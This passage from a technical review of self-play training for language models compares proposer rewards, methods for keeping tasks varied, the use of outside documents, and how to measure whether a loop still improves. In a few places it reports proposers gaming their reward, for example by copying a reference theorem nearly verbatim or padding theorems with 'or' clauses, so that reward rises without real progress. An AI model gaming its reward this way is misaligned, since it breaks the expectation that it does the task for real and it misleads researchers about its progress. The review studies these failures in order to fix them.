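The proposer never sees these problems. It writes several sets of 64 questions with answers, and a copy of the solver trains on each set for ten steps. Every question in a set then earns the same reward:

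$$R = \text{accuracy after training} - \text{accuracy before training}$$

The system measures accuracy on 64 of the hard problems and then discards the copy. If the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, which is less than one extra problem out of 64, the system keeps the copy trained on the best set as the new starting solver. The signal is therefore weak, and the system averages several training runs for each reward.

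SOAR grounds the proposer's reward but not the solver's, the reverse of SGS. The proposer supplies its own answers, which nothing outside the model checks, but its reward comes from real problems with known solutions.

Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh solvers on the hard problems together with the questions that had led SOAR to keep a new solver. They measured the share of test problems that a solver got right at least once in 32 attempts. On MATH, the share was 9.6% after training on the hard problems alone and about 19% with SOAR's questions added. Quadrupling the number of attempts per problem in ordinary training added only 2.8 points. On HARP, another competition set, SOAR's questions added 4.2 points.

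Proposers trained with a difficulty reward did worse on both sets and generated a much narrower range of questions. One of the three generated questions that helped the solver little or not at all.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 63% of SOAR's questions to be well posed but only 32.8% of its answers to be fully correct. The difficulty reward led to more correct answers (55%) but less improvement. This fits Wilson's finding that wrong labels can still push a model in a useful direction. SOAR also shows that a loop with unchecked answers can make progress if something outside the model measures the result, though this was shown only for a 3-billion-parameter model over at most 200 rounds.

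### Estimating improvement from gradients

Training a copy of the solver for every set of tasks is expensive. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the benefit of a single task without that extra training. It uses the gradient of the solver's loss, which describes how the loss changes as each weight changes. If $g$ is the gradient for a proposed task with a verified solution, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient for a set of reference problems, then a small training step of size $\eta$ on the task lowers the reference loss by about

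$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$$

The inner product also grows with the size of $g$, so the reward uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

The reward is 1 if training on the task and training on the reference problems would push the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. A task is eligible only if the solver gets it right in some but not all attempts. Unlike in AZR, two programs that both have a solve rate of 0.25 can earn different rewards.

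The *CompassPlay* researchers tested this in AZR's setting with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never saw. The table gives average accuracy over the last quarter of 200 training steps, with the standard deviation across three runs where available:

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
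| Proposer not trained, one run | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty reward | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| *CompassPlay* | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

*CompassPlay* gains 1.5 points over the difficulty reward in coding and about 2.7 in mathematics. The coding result is more convincing because the gain is large compared with the variation between runs. In mathematics, the spread among the three *CompassPlay* runs is larger than the gain. *CompassPlay* also uses information in this comparison that the difficulty reward lacks, since worked mathematics solutions influence which coding tasks the proposer learns to write.

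A second experiment used the 3,323 Lean theorems from SGS. The proposer started from a theorem that the solver had already proved, with the solver's proof as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies, and in an earlier sample 77.5% differed from the original only in names and spacing. SGS gives its proposer much less reason to copy because it starts from theorems the solver has not yet proved. A copy would usually have a solve rate of zero and earn nothing.

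To discourage copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by $1-J$, where $J$ is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. A copy with $J = 0.9$ keeps a tenth of its reward. The share of close copies then fell below 0.5%.

With this change, *CompassPlay* needed 93 rounds to prove as many theorems as training with the difficulty reward did in 150, which saved 40% of the GPU-hours. But by round 150 it led by only 21 theorems, 2,031 to 2,010. New proofs come slowly late in training, so a small lead in theorems means a large saving in time. Each method was run only once, so the lead could also be due to chance.

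### A reward without reference problems

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) needs no reference problems because it compares each task with the solver's own recent progress. The proposer and solver networks both start from random weights. The proposer writes programs in a minimal language, and the solver learns to predict their output one byte at a time.

The researchers first considered rewarding difficulty. They rejected it because a program can make its output as hard to predict as it likes by adding random bytes, which contain nothing to learn. If $\theta_e$ is the solver's weights in round $e$, and $\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}$ its weights halfway through training so far, their reward for a program with output $y$ is

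$$r = \big|\big\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_e),\ P_e \odot (\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor} - \theta_e)\big\rangle\big|$$

$P_e$ scales each weight's change by the optimiser's current step size. The reward is high when the gradient is large and points in the direction the solver's weights have recently moved. The reasoning is that changes learned from real patterns accumulate over many rounds, while those caused by noise mostly cancel.

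Cowsik and colleagues tested several rewards on solvers with 1 million parameters. The table shows how well the solvers predicted web text and images, which were not part of their training. The scores are in bits per byte, where lower is better and treating all bytes as equally likely gives 8:

| Reward | Web text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with recent progress | 5.34 | 5.96 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 |
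| Measured fall in loss after an update | 7.40 | 7.59 |
| None: random programs | 7.75 | 7.83 |
| Alignment, with the sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 |

Rewarding the proposer for the directly measured fall in loss worked poorly, and worse than using an estimate of learning, partly because some of those runs became unstable. Shuffled rewards no longer favoured any particular program, yet on text they kept about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs. On images they kept little more than a third. Much of the benefit on text must therefore come from other parts of the system, such as replaying and modifying old programs.

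This is early evidence for a proposer reward that needs no outside problems. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters and predicted bytes instead of solving reasoning problems. The researchers chose this reward after trying several at small scale. They also used text and DNA data to tune the training settings, but never to update the weights.

### Cost and reference problems

*CompassPlay*'s coding results look less impressive at equal compute. Its gradient calculations raise the time per step from 163 seconds with the difficulty reward to 222, so 200 steps take 95 GPU-hours instead of 71. *CompassPlay* is behind in both coding and mathematics after 40 GPU-hours, and leads by less than a point in both after 69. The runs with the difficulty reward ended at 71 GPU-hours, so it is unclear whether they would have kept up for longer.

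SOAR requires much more compute. *CompassPlay* rebuilt it for a coding experiment, where each step required 16 separate training runs of the solver. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, and the model ended with lower scores than it started with. That single run is weak evidence of how well SOAR can work, since the rebuilt version differed from the original in five ways, but the extra training runs are part of the original method.

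Tasks can also be adapted without training the proposer. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses a frozen model to rewrite each task, and favours rewrites on which the solver's answers are closer to an even split. After three rounds, its mathematics accuracy was competitive with R-Zero's, and it took 52–61% less time. Some of the time saved may come from the smaller question pools used in the comparisons on Qwen models. The labels also come from majority votes. Three rounds are too few to show whether the frozen model would run out of useful tasks, as one did in SGS.

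The choice of reward also depends on what outside material is available. SGS needs only the statements of its target theorems, because Lean can check any proof the solver finds. SOAR needs problems with known final answers, and *CompassPlay*'s coding version needs full worked solutions. Thirty-two worked solutions are easy to collect for school mathematics, but nobody can supply them for an unsolved research problem. SGS could still use such a problem as a target if someone can state it in Lean.

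## Keeping tasks varied and bringing in outside material

A difficulty reward scores each question on its own, so the proposer gets nothing extra for writing a new kind of question. If one type earns slightly more than the others, training makes it more common. The replicator equation, used earlier for majority voting, gives the rate. For two types of question $a$ and $b$ with probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$ and average rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$,

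$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = r_a - r_b$$

If one task type keeps earning slightly more reward than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially. As the solver improves, the reward for a common type should eventually fall, but the proposer can then switch to a close variation or return to a type it used several rounds earlier.

### The same skill in different words

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within a batch. It would find nothing in common between these two:

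- A farmer counts 35 heads and 94 legs among her chickens and rabbits. How many rabbits does she own?
- Twenty vehicles, all cars or motorcycles, stand on 56 wheels. Find the number of cars.

Both problems can be solved the same way. If every animal had two legs, there would be 70 legs. Each rabbit adds two more, so the 24 extra legs mean there are 12 rabbits. The same subtraction and halving gives 8 cars in the second problem.

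In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) call this kind of false variety a "surface diversity illusion". They also describe a "local diversity illusion", which arises because the penalty covers only the current batch, so repeating a question from an earlier round is not penalized. Their examples of the surface illusion include three requests, from different rounds, to count the arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. These requests are a better example of repetition across rounds, because they share most of their words and a wording penalty would probably have caught them if they had appeared in the same batch.

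In R-Zero, the repetition penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. GPT-4o judged 71% of new questions to be duplicates of earlier ones at first, and 84% later. Its instructions were to count any two problems with the same core method as duplicates and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, so the rise is more informative than the percentages themselves.

R-Diverse changes what the penalty compares and how far back the comparison goes. A code model translates each question into a short Python function with neutral variable names, and a second model turns the function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar functions. The farm and vehicle questions would become almost the same function. The system uses this code only to compare questions and never runs it.

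It also stores the embedding of every past question that passed the difficulty filter. If $m$ is a new question's highest cosine similarity to any stored question, and $\bar m$ is its average similarity to all of them, the added penalty is

$$\tfrac12\max(0,\ m-0.5) + \tfrac12\max(0,\ \bar m-0.25)$$

A question with $m = 0.9$ and $\bar m = 0.35$ loses 0.25, half the most a question can earn for its difficulty in this system. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set in each round, to keep it from forgetting earlier skills.

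With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse's average mathematics score rose in all five rounds, from 42.6 to 52.6, while R-Zero's peaked at 49.1 after the third round and fell back to 42.9 after the fifth. With the 8B model, R-Diverse finished at 56.5 and R-Zero at 53.1. The share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory penalty and replay lowered the 4B score to 49.6, and going back to comparing wording lowered it to 50.5. The paper gives a single score for each version, so the ranking of the parts is uncertain.

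R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's majority-vote labels, so its solver's reward is as ungrounded as R-Zero's. Its results suggest that much of R-Zero's decline came from repetitive questions and not only from wrong labels. But its five rounds gave the solver only 75 training steps, too few to rule out the later collapse that majority voting can cause.

### Blocking words at random

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the proposer can write without changing its reward. Before each batch, the system randomly picks 15% or 25% of the model's tokens (words and pieces of words) and sets their probability to zero, except for the few that the required format needs. This mask applies both when the proposer trains and when it writes questions for the solver.

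Because the mask keeps changing, the proposer cannot rely on a fixed template. A question that needs 20 particular tokens would survive a 25% mask with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. But a proposer that can't use "rabbits" can write "goats" and test the same skill, so experiments are needed to show whether masking produces real variety.

The researchers tested masking in R-Zero's setting, except that they rewarded the solver for matching the proposer's stated answer instead of a majority vote. Without a mask, nearly all the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds, after which the estimated number of distinct question types stopped changing. The standard measure of shared wording stayed flat throughout and did not detect the narrowing. With a 25% mask, the estimated number of types kept rising and was about 15 higher than without one.

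The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests after five rounds, over three runs:

| Model | Untrained | No mask | 15% masked | 25% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The 4.4-point gain for the 8B model is about two and a half standard errors, if errors on the six tests are independent. The one-point gain for the 4B model could easily be due to chance, and the stronger mask made that model worse. Two methods designed to keep the proposer's entropy from collapsing brought the 8B model to about 41.5 but hardly changed the length or structure of its questions.

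Masking does not make the answers more reliable. In the last round, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with 32% of the answers to questions of suitable difficulty without a mask and 23% with the 25% mask. However, the masked 8B proposer wrote 1,408 such questions, compared with 510 without the mask, so it still produced twice as many with correct answers.

To measure the value of the questions separately from the noise in their answers, Dineen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini solve the last round's questions, kept those where the answers matched, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on the masked proposer's questions scored 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on the unmasked proposer's. But when an 8B proposer wrote questions for a 4B solver, the mask lowered the score by 1.4 points.

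### Narrowing with a reliable checker

Narrowing can occur even when rewards are grounded. R-Zero's labels are often wrong, but a student project at Stanford University found the same narrowing with a checker that makes no mistakes. The task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 25 + 7 × 3 = 46, and fixed rules check the answer.

The proposer was a small network of about 70,000 parameters, not a language model. It chose how many numbers a problem would have, how large they would be and how large the target would be. A program then generated problems to match and discarded any without a solution. The solver was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. If $p$ is its solve rate over 16 attempts and $H$ is the entropy of the proposer's choices, the proposer's reward was

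$$p(1-p) + \lambda H$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the proposer's entropy fell to zero, and it settled on one hard combination of settings. The solver's accuracy on test problems with three or four numbers was 48.9% after 25 steps and 40.5% after 100. The other sources of problems did better:

| Source of training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 59.0% |
| Random settings | 49.4% |
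| Proposer, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 40.5% |
| Proposer, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 51.4% |
| Proposer, $\lambda = 0.3$, with half the problems from the dataset | 58.3% |

The test had only 50 problems and some runs stopped early, so differences of a few points mean little. But the narrowed proposer was 18.5 points behind the fixed dataset, although every problem had a solution and the rules judged every answer correctly. Similarly, padded "or" theorems came to dominate Bailey and colleagues' run, even though Lean checked every proof.

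A stronger entropy bonus prevented the narrowing but raised accuracy only to about the level of random settings. Mixing in existing problems produced the rest of the recovery, though the trained proposer still did no better than the dataset alone.

### Whether a closed loop can run out of things to teach

Even with varied tasks, a loop might run out of new things for the model to learn. Pu and colleagues' fully grounded run levelled off as few new tasks passed its filter. Liu, Qi and colleagues offer a general explanation in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (ICML 2026). They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contains additional information that the model can learn.

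A closed loop may teach a solver something even though it only transforms what is already in the model's weights. By Claude Shannon's standard measure of information, transforming a fixed source creates no new information, but that measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Suppose the proposer multiplies 89 by 97 and asks for the factors of 8,633. The question already determines the answer, so such an observer would learn nothing from being told it. A real solver has to work the answer out, and practice may teach it a method. AlphaZero is an extreme case, since the rules of chess already determine which moves are best.

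Liu, Qi and colleagues therefore define learnable information relative to a learner of limited size $C$ and computation $T$. Among all the models $P$ within those limits, they take the one that describes the data $X$ most briefly:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{C,T}} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big] \Big\}$$

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. The learnable information, called epiplexity, is $|P^*|$, the length of the best model. Useful training data has a large first term. The second term measures what still looks random to this learner. Both terms are small for a million copies of one digit. For a million coin tosses, the second term is large, but there is nothing to learn.

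The theoretical part of the argument relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A learner with limited computation finds it harder to predict such a function's input from its output than its output from its input, and the gap grows with the length of the input. This helps explain how a model can set problems that it cannot solve, as in AZR's abduction tasks. However, by definition no feasible training could teach a solver to reverse a one-way function, so proving this gap in difficulty does not show that practice can close it. Liu, Qi and colleagues accept that tasks too far beyond the solver look like noise to it.

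Some researchers conclude that a self-play loop needs a proposer and checker that improve along with the solver, a model whose size or thinking time grows, and an active search for outside information.

Their experiments use AZR's three kinds of code task. To estimate epiplexity, they add up a model's prediction loss on each batch before it trains on that batch, then subtract the trained model's loss on the same data. Induction tasks contained much more learnable information than deduction or abduction tasks, which fits the drop in AZR's score when Zhao and colleagues left induction out. As the solver's size increased, the estimate of learnable information first rose and then fell, which the researchers attribute to larger models memorising the data.

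In a second experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model by self-play for nine rounds. The solver's reward rose on all three kinds of task, but epiplexity fluctuated. They interpret this as evidence that reward can improve without a steady gain in what the model can learn from the tasks.

The estimates for all three tasks jumped between two levels, which suggests a simpler explanation. For induction, every estimate was either about 76,000 bits or about 460,000 to 474,000 bits. The method takes its estimate from whichever pass through the data gives the shortest total description, so the estimate could jump if the best pass changed from one round to the next, even if the tasks had hardly changed.

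The argument also doesn't establish when a closed loop will run out of learnable information. A limit on what a model can extract from its own weights might be far beyond what current runs reach. Liu, Qi and colleagues did not test their three remedies, and they acknowledge that learnable information need not be useful for the task. For example, Dineen and colleagues measured about 35% higher epiplexity with the 25% mask, but that mask made the 4B solver worse.

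### Letting in outside text

Other researchers open the loop to text from outside. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, give the proposer a document that the solver cannot see. In R-Few, the system that Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) present in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, the proposer's prompt contains a few human-written questions. Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, let both roles use a search engine. All three supply new subject matter, but they differ in how they mark the solver's answers:

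| System | Outside material | What the solver's answer has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 20,000 web documents | The answer the proposer took from the document |
| R-Few | About 2,300 or 11,600 human questions with answers | The human answer, or a majority vote on invented questions |
| Dr. Zero | Search over Wikipedia | The answer the proposer wrote after searching |

### SPICE: a document the solver cannot see

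In SPICE, one model plays both roles. As proposer, it reads a passage of up to about 6,000 tokens and writes a multiple-choice or free-form question with an answer. As solver, it answers the question without seeing the passage. The proposer's reward is highest when four of the solver's eight attempts are correct. Hiding the passage from the solver gives the proposer an advantage that it lacks in other self-play loops, where both roles have the same information.

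Liu, Jin and colleagues trained four base models and ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero themselves for comparison. The scores are averages over eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
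| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE scored highest in every comparison, but it differs from the other two systems in more than its use of documents. In a closer comparison, the Qwen 4B model scored 43.9 when trained with documents and 40.7 without them. Self-play without documents raised the score by 4.9 points, and the documents added another 3.2. Two other runs in the paper also scored exactly 40.7, and there are no repeated runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

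One of those other runs used SPICE with AZR's reward of $1-s$. The same system scored 43.6 with R-Zero's reward, which peaks at an even split, and 44.9 with its own. This compares the AZR and R-Zero rewards more directly than comparing the two systems' separate results would, and it favours R-Zero's.

The choice of documents also affected what the model learned. It averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning with mathematics pages alone, and 44.4 and 37.0 with general pages alone.

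Basing a question on a document does not guarantee that the stored answer is right. SPICE counts a question as valid if it has the correct format, and the model extracts the answer itself. In one printed example, the passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun, 149,600,000 km. The proposer generates a question about an imaginary planet whose moon is as wide as ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The question is how far away the star is, and the stored answer is 149,600,000 km, the passage's figure for the distance between the Earth and the Sun.

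The calculation gives about 149,700,000 km, so the answer is close enough. But the proposer chose the 374,000 km figure itself. If it had written 187,000 km, the right answer would have been another of the four options, 74,800,000 km, and the system would not have detected the error. The document grounds the subject matter and often the final value, but not the reasoning that connects the question to the answer.

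On a web page updated in June 2026, *SPICE*'s first author concedes that this interaction with the outside world is thin and that the tasks still come from text people wrote. The author also reports no sign of saturation and concludes that the documents, not the loop, set the limit. The evidence for that is slight, because over 640 steps with 128 documents each, the model used each document only about four times.

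### R-Few: human examples in the prompt

R-Few adds a small amount of human-written data to R-Zero. The proposer's prompt for each question contains zero to five human-written examples, drawn at random from a pool of 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 web questions. With zero examples, the proposer works as it does in R-Zero. The solver trains on both human-written and proposer-written questions, but only those for which its solve rate is in the middle of the range.

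Yu, Liang and colleagues tracked question variety by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words. In R-Zero, the count fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then recovered. The recovery was misleading because the questions had become much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs. With R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable.

In R-Few, the examples in the prompt only guide the invented questions, whose labels still come from a majority vote. But the solver also earns rewards for matching human answers, which is ordinary supervised training. R-Few scored higher than R-Zero, but no version in the paper kept the examples in the prompt while leaving the human answers out of the solver's training, so the gain could have come from more varied questions, correct labels or both.

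### Dr. Zero and Agent0: search and tools

Agent0, a 2025 system by Xia and colleagues, trains a model to use tools as it reasons. Using tools does not by itself ground the solver's reward, because a calculator, for example, can return the correct result for a calculation that the model set up wrongly.

Search has a similar limitation. In Dr. Zero, the proposer starts from a passage, looks up related ones and writes a question with a short answer. The solver then runs its own searches to answer the question. Each question requires one to four linked facts, such as a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The proposer's instructions require the retrieved text to support every step, but the solver's reward depends only on matching the proposer's answer. Yue and colleagues say these instructions reduce wrong and ambiguous answers but don't eliminate them.

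Dr. Zero reports that earlier methods mostly produced one-step questions. It instead uses a fixed mix of one-, two-, three- and four-step questions in the ratio 4:3:2:1, and compares each question's reward only with those of questions that have the same number of steps. This comparison also saves computation, because the proposer no longer has to write several questions from each starting passage.

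With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Dr. Zero answered an average of 32.6% of questions correctly across seven tests. R-Zero with the same search tool scored 25.6%, and Search-R1, a system trained on human questions, scored 32.7%. Varying the number of steps more, with an equal mix of the four lengths, lowered the 3B Dr. Zero model's score to 31.4%.

The gains also largely stopped after the first round, even though the whole of English Wikipedia remained available. The 3B model scored 30.4%, 31.9% and 32.6% after successive rounds, and the 7B model scored 36.6%, 37.2% and 36.0%. Yue and colleagues attribute some of the 7B model's instability to a fault in how the system recorded text across several searches, a problem that more outside material would not fix.

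## Measuring whether a loop is still improving

Several of the metrics tracked in a self-play loop can keep rising after the solver has stopped improving. To judge a claimed success, a reader needs to know which tasks the metric covers, what graded the answers, and how many checkpoints or runs the researchers chose from.

### Curves that mislead

Training reward depends on the tasks as well as the solver. R-Few's solver gets a new set of proposed questions every ten steps, and Yu, Liang and colleagues report that its reward drops sharply each time. This happens because the new questions are harder, not because the solver has become worse. Easier questions would likewise raise the reward without the solver improving.

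Reward can also diverge from ability when the tasks are fixed and the answers are correct. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 human-written problems. After the fifth pass through the data, the model's success rate on those problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72%.

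Agreement among the solver's answers is a poor measure of accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew 64 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but moderately common answers could be either. R-Zero's task filter keeps questions with moderate agreement, so agreement is least informative on the questions its solver trains on.

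The number of tasks at a suitable difficulty can also rise for reasons other than improvement, as it did when Bailey and colleagues' proposer padded its theorems with "or" clauses.

A model's best-checkpoint score doesn't show whether it kept improving afterwards. *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained models on invented questions about computer-drawn pictures, and its results table highlights each model's highest score. The 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 50.2 to 53.5 in the first iteration, then fell to 52.8 and rose again to 53.4. The highest score gives a gain of 3.3 points, all of which came in the first iteration.

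Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint also favours lucky ones. Suppose ten checkpoints have the same true accuracy, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Choosing the checkpoint on one test and reporting its score on another avoids this bias.

### Measurements that inform

The most direct measurement is the solver's accuracy on held-out tasks of the kind it practises, with its answers graded by something outside the model. Even an ungrounded loop needs outside answers for this, though it never trains on them. Comparing the training reward with checked accuracy on the same tasks gives an earlier warning, since Pu and colleagues saw the gap between the two widen well before held-out accuracy collapsed.

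Small changes in accuracy need a margin of error. Suppose that on a 500-question test, a later checkpoint gets 45 questions right that the earlier one missed, and misses 40 that the earlier one got right. Accuracy rises by one point, but the standard error of that change is about 1.8 points.

Holding one role fixed separates the solver's progress from changes in the tasks. Liu, Jin and colleagues did this with SPICE, using versions saved between steps 200 and 640. With the proposer fixed at step 200, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85% as the solver trained. With the solver fixed at step 200, the pass rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer trained. Both roles had therefore changed in the intended direction, although the proposer still supplied the answers, which could be wrong.

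Counting the distinct skills in the proposed tasks shows whether the loop is still proposing tasks that require new skills. The count should be based on comparing solution methods across all rounds, as Li, He and colleagues did in R-Diverse.

A fixed set of hard problems, like Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems, gives the clearest evidence of new ability. But their cumulative solve rate counts every theorem the solver has ever proved, so it wouldn't fall even if the solver could no longer prove half of them. The current solve rate on the same set would show that loss. Estimating the ceiling that the solve rate approaches over a long run, as they did, helps to distinguish slow progress from a plateau.

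### New ability or sharper use of old ability

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Researchers usually estimate pass@k by drawing $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$. If $c$ of them are right, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

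Consider a test with two problems. Training makes the solver much better at problem A and slightly worse at problem B:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A in one attempt | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of solving B in one attempt | 5% | 1% |
| Average pass@1 | 17.5% | 40.5% |
| Average pass@64 | 98.1% | 73.7% |

Pass@1 more than doubles because the solver has become reliable on a problem it could already solve. Pass@64 falls because 64 attempts were already enough to solve A but now fail on B about half the time. If the solver instead gained a new ability, such as a 2% chance of solving a third problem it could never solve before, pass@1 on that problem would rise by 2 points and pass@64 by 73.

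The same crossover occurs in practice. Chen, Zheng and colleagues report these scores on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with GRPO:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| After | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found such crossovers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more often, without teaching it new ones. To check whether lucky guesses were inflating the base model's score when it got many attempts, they read its solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning.

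Chen, Zheng and colleagues dispute the conclusion. If a solver gets a problem right in one of eight training attempts, its pass@256 is probably close to 1 already, so further training on that problem cannot raise it and may narrow the range of solutions. They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After training, the model could solve some of these, but it could no longer solve a larger number of problems that it had solved before, so the gain did not show in the total. When they updated the model only on problems with no correct attempt, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

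A count of newly solved problems needs a control. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Even without training, it then has about a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256. Testing the base model a second time shows how many "new" solutions are due to luck.

Later studies found that the outcome depends on the task and the training. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early, then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that a trained agent's lead over its base model widened with more attempts, but only on tasks that required gathering information in several linked steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by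 adding guidance from a teacher model, which a closed self-play loop does not have.

### Inside an Absolute Zero run

Chae and colleagues applied these measurements to self-play in October 2025, using the Absolute Zero code with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder models. On two programming tests and AIME, the trained models beat the base models when given few attempts but fell behind when given many. The gap with many attempts was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether self-play had narrowed the models' abilities.

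They argue that self-play cannot produce solutions that the base model gives zero probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability. Training that raised a solution's chance from one in a billion to one in ten would not violate this limit, but in practice it would count as a new ability.

To track difficulty, the researchers collected 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and had two fixed models answer each one eight times. Later tasks had lower solve rates and drew longer answers, so the proposer was writing harder tasks. The trained model also adjusted its answer length to task difficulty more than the base model did.

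Entropy fell during training at both sizes, but it fell more slowly when the proposer was frozen. The proposer's outputs stayed more varied than the solver's. Chae and colleagues suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared weights. An external checker did not prevent the loss of variety here or in Bailey and colleagues' CISPO run.

They also measured update sparsity, the share of a model's weights that training leaves unchanged:

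$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{number of weights that changed}}{\text{total number of weights}}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model, $S$ was about 45.7%, lower than for models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and higher than for models trained to imitate worked solutions. The comparison used publicly released models, which may also differ in training length and settings, so self-play may not explain the difference. The number of changed weights also does not show whether the changes were useful.

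In the last experiment, the proposer's reward peaked at a solve rate of one half, as R-Zero's does, instead of favouring harder tasks, and validation accuracy ended 2% lower. Liu, Jin and colleagues report that R-Zero's reward did better than AZR's in SPICE, but their row for SPICE with AZR's reward is probably a copy of their separate Absolute Zero run, since the two match to the decimal on all eleven tests. If so, they never tested AZR's reward within SPICE, and their result is no evidence that R-Zero's reward is better.

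Chae and colleagues conclude that the proposer is the critical component, but their experiments barely test this. The conclusion also fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that training the proposer added only 1.4 points.

### Grounded and ungrounded loops side by side

The R-Few and *SPICE* papers both compare R-Zero, Absolute Zero and SPICE on the same base models. This is R-Few's version, with averages over five mathematics tests and four tests of general reasoning:

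| Training | Source of the answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Executor | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, with 5% of the human data | Human answers and majority vote | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |

R-Zero scores slightly higher than Absolute Zero, and the two systems that bring in outside text or questions score higher than both. So on these tests, new subject matter seems to have helped more than execution did.

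However, it is not settled whether R-Zero or Absolute Zero scores higher. Yu, Liang and colleagues reran only the base models and R-Zero, and copied the Absolute Zero and SPICE scores from *SPICE*. *SPICE* also includes two AIME tests, and with them Absolute Zero leads R-Zero by 1.2 points at 4B and 0.2 at 8B. Without them, R-Zero leads by 0.9 points at 8B.

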